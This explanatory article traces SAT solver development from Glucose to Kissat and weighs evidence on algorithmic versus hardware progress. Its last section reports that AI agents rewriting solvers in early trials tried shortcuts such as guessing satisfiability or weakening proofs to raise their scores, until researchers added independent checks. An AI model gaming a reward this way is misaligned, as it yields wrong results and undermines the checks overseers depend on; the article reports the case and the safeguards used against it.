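The first version of Glucose removes up to half of its learned clauses at each clean-up. The first clean-up comes after 20,000 conflicts, and each later interval is 500 conflicts longer than the one before, whatever the size of the formula. The version for the 2009 competition, which Audemard, Katsirelos and Simon describe in *GLUCOSE 1.1*, removes the clauses with the highest LBD first and uses activity to break ties. Glucose keeps glue clauses permanently, as Li, Xiao and Xu note in *On Reducing Clause Database in Glucose*.

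Glucose 2, from 2011, shortened the interval to 4,000 + 300x conflicts, so a run of 100,000 conflicts has 16 clean-ups instead of 4. Audemard and Simon (2012), in *GLUCOSE 2.1 Aggressive but Reactive Clause Database Management, Dynamic Restarts*, describe two safeguards they added. The solver postpones the next clean-up if at least half of the clauses have a very low LBD. It also recalculates a clause's LBD when it uses the clause in propagation, and if the value has fallen, it protects the clause from deletion for one round.

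### Restarting when the new clauses are bad

Chaff restarted on a fixed schedule, and MiniSat at first restarted less and less often as the search went on. Glucose decides when to restart during the search by comparing recent conflicts with the whole run. The 2009 competition version restarted when 0.7 times the average decision level over the last 100 conflicts was greater than the average over the whole run. Later versions make the same kind of comparison using LBD. *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes* (Biere and Fröhlich, 2015) gives the constants as 50 clauses and a factor of 0.8, so the solver restarts when the average LBD of the last 50 learned clauses is more than 25% above the overall average, for example above 10 when the overall average is 8.

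Frequent restarts help mainly on unsatisfiable formulas. Biere and Fröhlich tested fixed restart intervals in Biere's solver Lingeling on 300 competition instances, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Lingeling solved 90 unsatisfiable and 49 satisfiable instances when it restarted every 8 conflicts, and 85 unsatisfiable and 83 satisfiable instances when it restarted every 256. To do better on satisfiable formulas, Glucose 2.1 blocks a restart when unusually many variables have values, because the solver may be close to a solution.

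Lingeling solved at most 168 of the 300 instances with a fixed restart interval, 178 with Glucose's scheme, and 181 with that scheme and a smoother way of calculating the averages. This is good evidence for the scheme because the gain appeared in a rival solver with different code.

### What Audemard and Simon measured

Audemard and Simon first changed MiniSat one step at a time and ran each version on 200 instances, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

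| Version | Solved | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MiniSat | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Frequent deletion, ranked by activity | 74 | 41 | 33 |
| MiniSat's own schedule, ranked by LBD | 79 | 47 | 32 |
| Frequent deletion, ranked by LBD | 82 | 45 | 37 |

Ranking learned clauses by LBD helped more than deleting them often, and only the version with both changes solved more unsatisfiable instances than the original. Some of these differences are only two or three instances and could easily be luck.

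The larger test used 234 industrial instances from the 2007 competition, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. Glucose solved 176, including 22 that none of the other solvers could. PicoSAT, the best of the others, solved 153, MiniSat solved 132, and the 2001 version of zChaff solved 84. A version of MiniSat with phase saving and a similar restart schedule, which is the fairest comparison, solved 136. Glucose's clause management probably accounts for most of the 40 additional instances, although Glucose also restarted more often and gave extra activity to some variables.

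In each comparison, on the instances that both solvers finished, Glucose was only 2.1 times faster than MiniSat and 1.2 times faster than PicoSAT, although Audemard and Simon describe the improvement as "an order of magnitude". Glucose's advantage was mostly on harder instances, where the other solvers slowed down or ran out of time. Glucose solved 101 unsatisfiable formulas and PicoSAT solved 78, but each solved 75 satisfiable ones. Glucose did poorly on a family of cryptographic formulas, on which decision levels had risen during MiniSat's searches.

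### Does a solver that forgets still finish?

In the second phase of the 2011 competition, Glucose 2 learned roughly 973 million clauses on the application and crafted instances, according to *About Glucose*, the solver's page at LaBRI, the Bordeaux computer science laboratory. It deleted 909 million of them, more than 93%. Deleting clauses cannot make an answer wrong, but, as in Chaff, it could make the solver repeat the same search forever.

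Glucose solves this problem in theory by lengthening the intervals between clean-ups. Within an interval, every conflict produces a clause that the solver does not yet have, and only 3ⁿ clauses exist over n variables, since each variable can occur plainly, negated or not at all. Once an interval is longer than 3ⁿ conflicts, the solver must finish within it. For 100 variables, 3ⁿ is about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so the guarantee has no practical value. Users accept the risk because, on most industrial formulas, a solver that propagates quickly gets further within the time limit than one that keeps every learned clause.

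### From Glucose to Kissat

In 2009, Glucose 1.0 came first on unsatisfiable application instances and second on application instances overall. Glucose 2.0 won the application category in 2011. In 2012, version 2.1 was the best solver in that category that did not combine several solvers, according to LRI's announcement, *GLUCOSE 2.1 SAT SOLVER WON THE SAT 2012 CHALLENGE* (2012). Solvers of the Maple family won from 2016 to 2019. They combined code from MiniSat with LBD and other ideas from Glucose, and added a new rule for guesses, which favours variables that have recently contributed to learned clauses at a high rate while they had a value. The 2017 winner won because of vivification, according to *Clause Vivification by Unit Propagation in CDCL SAT Solvers* (2018). To vivify (a ∨ b ∨ c), the solver sets a to false and propagates. If b becomes false, the solver can replace the clause with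 (a ∨ c).

Vivification is a form of inprocessing, which simplifies the formula at intervals during the search. Biere's group built its solvers Lingeling, CaDiCaL and Kissat around inprocessing. Biere (2024) lists Kissat or a version of it as the winner of the SAT Competition from 2020 to 2022, and a version of CaDiCaL as the winner in 2023. In 2024 Kissat took all three first places in the main track, and the runners-up were descendants of its earlier versions (University of Freiburg, *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, 2024). The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 instances (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma and solved 276 instances within 5,000 seconds each (SAtRes, *Our FLoC 2026*, 2026). The two totals are not comparable, because the instances change every year. Satsuma adds constraints that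 rule out symmetrical copies of the same assignment (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, *Satsuma*, 2026). In the pigeonhole formula, for example, swapping two pigeons leaves the formula unchanged. Such constraints do not follow from the formula by resolution, so Haken's lower bound no longer applies once a solver has added them.

Kissat still has the main parts of all three older programs. It watches two literals per clause and learns at the first UIP, as Chaff did. It shortens learned clauses and eliminates variables, as later versions of MiniSat did, though it also eliminates variables during the search. It alternates between exponential VSIDS and a simpler queue of recently active variables to choose its guesses, and it restarts often by a rule like Glucose's when it uses the queue. LBD determines which clauses it keeps. Course notes from the University of Freiburg describe a current solver that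 keeps every clause with an LBD of 2 or less and regularly deletes half of the others. LBD in these notes is one lower than in Audemard and Simon's definition, so this corresponds to an LBD of 3 or less in Glucose.

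## How much have SAT solvers improved, and how much of that is due to algorithms?

The number of instances that the SAT Competition's winner solves each year is a poor measure of progress, because the instances change. In *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024) report that the 2020 version of Kissat, run on the same machines, solved 276 of the 400 instances from 2022 but only 220 of the 400 from 2023. The organisers also sometimes change the machines and the time and memory limits. To measure progress, researchers have to hold some of these conditions fixed, and four attempts to do so have given quite different results.

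### Repeated instances, 2007 to 2011

Some instances appear in more than one competition, and Grace (2013) used them in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* to estimate how fast solvers were improving. She wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as evidence for forecasts of how quickly AI might improve. Her main sample has 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. For each instance, she divided the best time in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one.

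The average ratio over two years was 0.65, or 19% less time each year (0.806² ≈ 0.65). At that rate, solvers double in speed about every 3.2 years. The report's summary gives 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem, which is lower than the 19% from its tables.

Rates of improvement also differed widely from the average, both between periods and between easy and hard instances. Solving times fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011, although only 51 of the 189 comparisons come from the second period. The organisers used the same machines in 2007 and 2009 but switched for 2011 to processors with a lower clock speed and four times as much cache. Grace thought this change was probably too small to explain the faster progress. Times fell by 24% a year on instances that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% on those that had taken less than one second.

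The 19% is probably an underestimate, because the average leaves out instances that no solver could finish in the earlier competition, which is where the largest gains would be. But the competition publishes its instances, so developers could have tuned their solvers to the repeated ones. Grace checked this with randomly generated instances, which are new every time. Their solving times fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile and 29% at the 75th, so tuning can't account for most of the improvement.

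Progress looks far faster on instances chosen after the fact. Grace reproduces a list of solving times that Marques-Silva compiled to illustrate how much solvers had improved. One formula took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. That is a speedup of about 180,000 times in seven years, though it's unclear which machines produced these times. Someone who already knows the results will tend to pick formulas on which a new technique worked very well. Even so, a later list by Marques-Silva includes a formula on which newer solvers were slower than Chaff, which took 17 seconds, while MiniSat took 111 and the 2008 version of PicoSAT took 45.

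### Thirty years of solvers on the same machines

The SAT Museum covers a much longer period. Biere and colleagues collected past competition winners and a few other historic solvers, repaired the old code to run on a modern system, and ran everything on identical machines from 2016 with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. They repeated the tests on instances from several competitions, which shows whether the result depends on the year. The table gives the number of instances solved. The columns for 2011 and 2019 come from *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), and the others come from the 2024 talk. The last column covers 5,355 instances from the competition's 2022 anniversary track.

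| Solver | 2011 (300) | 2019 (400) | 2022 (400) | 2023 (400) | Anniversary (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, 1997 | 35 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 103 | 32 | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 193 | 178 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 212 | 187 | 191 | 165 | 3,214 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 242 | 258 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |

Biere and colleagues set up the Museum partly to answer the two creators of GRASP. Marques-Silva, in a 2019 talk, and Sakallah, at a 2023 seminar, had both said that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. The table shows that solvers kept improving. Kissat solved more than twice as many of the anniversary instances as Chaff, and 859 more than the 2008 version of MiniSat.

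It is harder to say whether any of this was a breakthrough. The number of anniversary instances solved rose by 1,312 in the seven years from Chaff to MiniSat 2008, and by 859 in the next twelve. The smaller gain may not mean that progress slowed, because the instances still unsolved in 2008 were also the harder ones, so each additional solution may have required a larger improvement. Biere and colleagues describe the yearly gains as mostly slow, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came with preprocessing around 2006. Another came between 2016 and 2020, and they attribute it to more aggressive variable elimination, the addition of local search, and rephasing, which periodically resets the values that a solver tries first.

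There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, all four researchers take part in the competition or help to organise it, and Biere wrote several of the winning solvers. They acknowledge that a favourable result serves their interests. Second, developers test new ideas on instances from earlier competitions, which gives newer solvers an advantage on those instances. For example, the 2022 winner solved 290 of the 2021 instances, while the 2021 winner it was based on solved 284. On the 2022 instances, which neither team had seen, the older solver solved 284 and the newer one solved 281.

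Tuning may therefore explain small differences between neighbouring years, but it can't explain the whole trend. The solvers rank in the same order on the 2023 instances, which were new to every solver in the table. Laurent Simon, one of Glucose's developers, suggested that the way organisers now select instances might favour newer solvers, but the order is also the same on the 2011 instances, which different organisers chose.

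The choice of instances matters more for the 2023 winner, a version of CaDiCaL. It solved 285 of the 2023 instances, 53 more than the 2022 winner, but nine fewer than that solver on the 2022 instances. Its main addition was a technique that introduces new variables to make a formula smaller. For example, the six clauses (a ∨ d), (a ∨ e), (b ∨ d), (b ∨ e), (c ∨ d) and (c ∨ e) become five with a new variable x: (¬x ∨ a), (¬x ∨ b), (¬x ∨ c), (x ∨ d) and (x ∨ e). This is a form of extended resolution, so it can help with pigeonhole formulas and similar puzzles. Teams submit both solvers and instances to the competition, and Biere and colleagues ask whether some teams had submitted formulas that suited their own techniques.

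### Less progress in incremental use

The competition gives a solver one formula at a time, so it does not measure performance on a series of related calls, which MiniSat supports through assumptions. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, which programs can solve by calling a SAT solver repeatedly. Biere and colleagues report that the newer solvers in this test were no better than MiniSat except on two families of instances.

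One possible reason is that elaborate simplification saves time in a long run but takes too much time when each call is short. The result does not hold for all incremental uses. Biere and two colleagues found that CaDiCaL was far better than MiniSat at finding a formula's backbone, the set of literals true in every satisfying assignment. In another comparison that the Museum paper cites, Dutertre tested solvers from 2019 on formulas from program and hardware analysis. They improved on MiniSat, but the second-best solver in the competition came only seventh in Dutertre's tests. The gain for a particular application may therefore be much smaller or much larger than the competition results suggest.

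### The Time Leap Challenge

The Museum ran every solver on the same hardware, so its results cannot show how much of the improvement came from faster computers. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that tried to measure this, the Time Leap Challenge. Three of the article's four authors had carried it out in 2020. They ran both old and new solvers on an old computer and a new one.

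The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999. The new one, bought in 2019, ran at 3 GHz. The old solvers were GRASP, the 2001 version of zChaff, and siege, from 2003. The new ones were Glucose, CaDiCaL and the MapleSAT version that won in 2019. Each run had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory. The table gives the average number of instances solved out of 200.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
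|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

In the direct comparison, new solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new one by 94 instances to 80. But the two groups tied at 124 when an instance counted as solved if any of a group's three solvers finished it. The experimenters concluded that there was no clear winner and that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

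A percentage for each factor is harder to justify, because it depends on which improvement is counted first. Together, new solvers and new hardware raised the average from 53 to 191, a gain of 138 instances. If the hardware improves first, it takes the old solvers from 53 to 80, a gain of 27, and algorithms account for the other 111. If the algorithms improve first, they raise the average from 53 to 94, a gain of 41, and hardware accounts for the other 97. Hardware's share is either 20% or 70%, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

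The shares differ so much because each improvement increases the effect of the other. New hardware alone adds 27 instances, new solvers alone add 41, and another 70 require both. Averaging over the two orders in which the improvements can be added credits 62 instances (45%) to hardware and 76 (55%) to algorithms, but this is only a convention for dividing a joint effect.

The experiment also included solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. His DPLL solver solved 6 instances on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his CDCL solver solved 31 and 98. Faster hardware helps much more when the algorithm has already made the search small. If a search takes twice as long with each additional variable, a computer ten times as fast can handle only about three more variables in the same time.

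Newer solvers may also depend on newer hardware. MapleSAT solved 195 instances on the 2019 computer, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the 1999 computer, where Glucose solved 106. The experimenters could not fully explain this, but they suspected that tuning for modern machines was partly responsible. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore be better use of large memories and caches. The Museum ran every solver on a modern machine, so its comparisons correspond to the step from 80 to 191, the order of counting that gives algorithms the larger share.

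### Wrong answers from old solvers

Biere and colleagues call the Time Leap experiment "bogus" because it did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. On one unsatisfiable formula, zChaff reported within 0.1 seconds that a solution existed, without making any guesses. GRASP gave the same wrong answer. The Museum's team counted nine further contradictions among the old solvers' results on new hardware and seven among the new solvers' results on an old Sparc machine. They traced wrong answers in their own tests to fixed limits in the code that reads the formula and to code unsuited to 64-bit machines. Codel and colleagues explain that the organisers of today's competition disqualify a solver that reports an incorrect solution and accept "unsatisfiable" only with a proof that a separate program can check.

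According to Biere and colleagues, correcting these errors would make the new solvers look much better in the direct race, and the experimenters promised to address them in an extended version. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, published in June 2023, contains no corrected figures. In it, Fichte and colleagues nevertheless write that algorithmic progress "dominates", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment's.

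GRASP's results are particularly suspicious. It solved 73 instances on the old computer, well ahead of zChaff's 48, and only 76 on the new one. But the Museum's repaired GRASP solved fewer instances than Chaff in every column of the table above. Without GRASP, the old solvers average 42.5 instances on the old computer and 82 on the new one. The total gain is then about 149, of which hardware accounts for about 40 if the computer is upgraded first, or 97 if the solvers are. Leaving GRASP out narrows the range for hardware's share only a little, to between 27% and 66%.

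Another limitation is that the new solvers on the new computer solved 191 of the 200 instances, so they had almost no room to do better. With harder instances, the total gain might have been larger, and the shares due to solvers and hardware might have been different.

### Solvers rewritten by AI agents

Until recently, people wrote all the algorithmic improvements in these comparisons. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents do most of the programming. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 competition, most of them versions of Kissat, and rewrote them over 70 cycles. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code. A cluster of 800 processors then ran the new solver on all 400 instances of the 2024 competition. *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with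 large language models* (2025) describes an earlier system that first split a solver into modules, because the code of Kissat or CaDiCaL was too long for most language models to process at once.

The agents' main target was PAR-2, the score the competition uses to rank solvers, where lower is better. It is the average time per instance, with every unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that needs 100, 500 and 3,000 seconds for three instances and fails on a fourth scores (100 + 500 + 3,000 + 10,000) / 4 = 3,400. On 400 instances, solving one more lowers the score by 12.5 to 25 seconds.

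Yu and colleagues then tested the results on the 2025 instances, which the agents had not used. The three best new solvers solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same machines, the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334, and the runner-up, another version of Kissat, solved 331. The new solvers also had lower PAR-2 scores than these two on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances. The change of machines alone let one of the two Kissat versions solve 7 more instances than in the competition, and the other 10 more. The best new solver's lead of 13 over the winner is not much larger than these gains, but it comes from runs on the same machines.

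By August 2025, the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB, one of that year's winning solvers, had also used language models to improve Kissat. According to *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, they used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose them and Claude 3.7 to write the code. Yu and colleagues' description of the 2025 winners as human-designed is therefore only partly true.

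Rewarding agents for solving more formulas can also reward cheating. In early trials without fixed rules, the agents tried shortcuts such as guessing that a formula was satisfiable, or weakening the proofs. Of 20 cycles, 7 failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. The researchers then banned such shortcuts and required every new version to pass two checks. It first had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas, and then solve a larger set on which separate programs checked every solution and every proof of unsatisfiability. No version that passed both checks gave a wrong answer on the competition instances. For the first 33 cycles, the researchers also withheld the PAR-2 score so that the agents would not optimise for it. The agents at first concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas, which raised the number solved, and worked more on satisfiable ones once their feedback included PAR-2.

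Yu and colleagues wrote the checking and testing programs by hand, stepped in when the agents could not fix crashes or wrong answers, and in later cycles suggested which strategies to pursue. Many of the changes combine or tune known techniques. For example, the new solvers vary the amount of vivification as the search proceeds and store their lists of watched literals more compactly. The researchers did not measure each change's contribution because the changes depend on each other too much to separate.

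The project cost less than $20,000, including about $1,900 for the language models. Most of the rest paid for roughly 90,000 hours of processor time. A single test on the 2024 instances could take up to 23 days on one processor, but the cluster finished it in under an hour and a half. Faster and cheaper hardware contributes to algorithmic progress by letting developers, human or AI, test many more ideas, but none of the comparisons of old and new solvers counts this as a gain from hardware.
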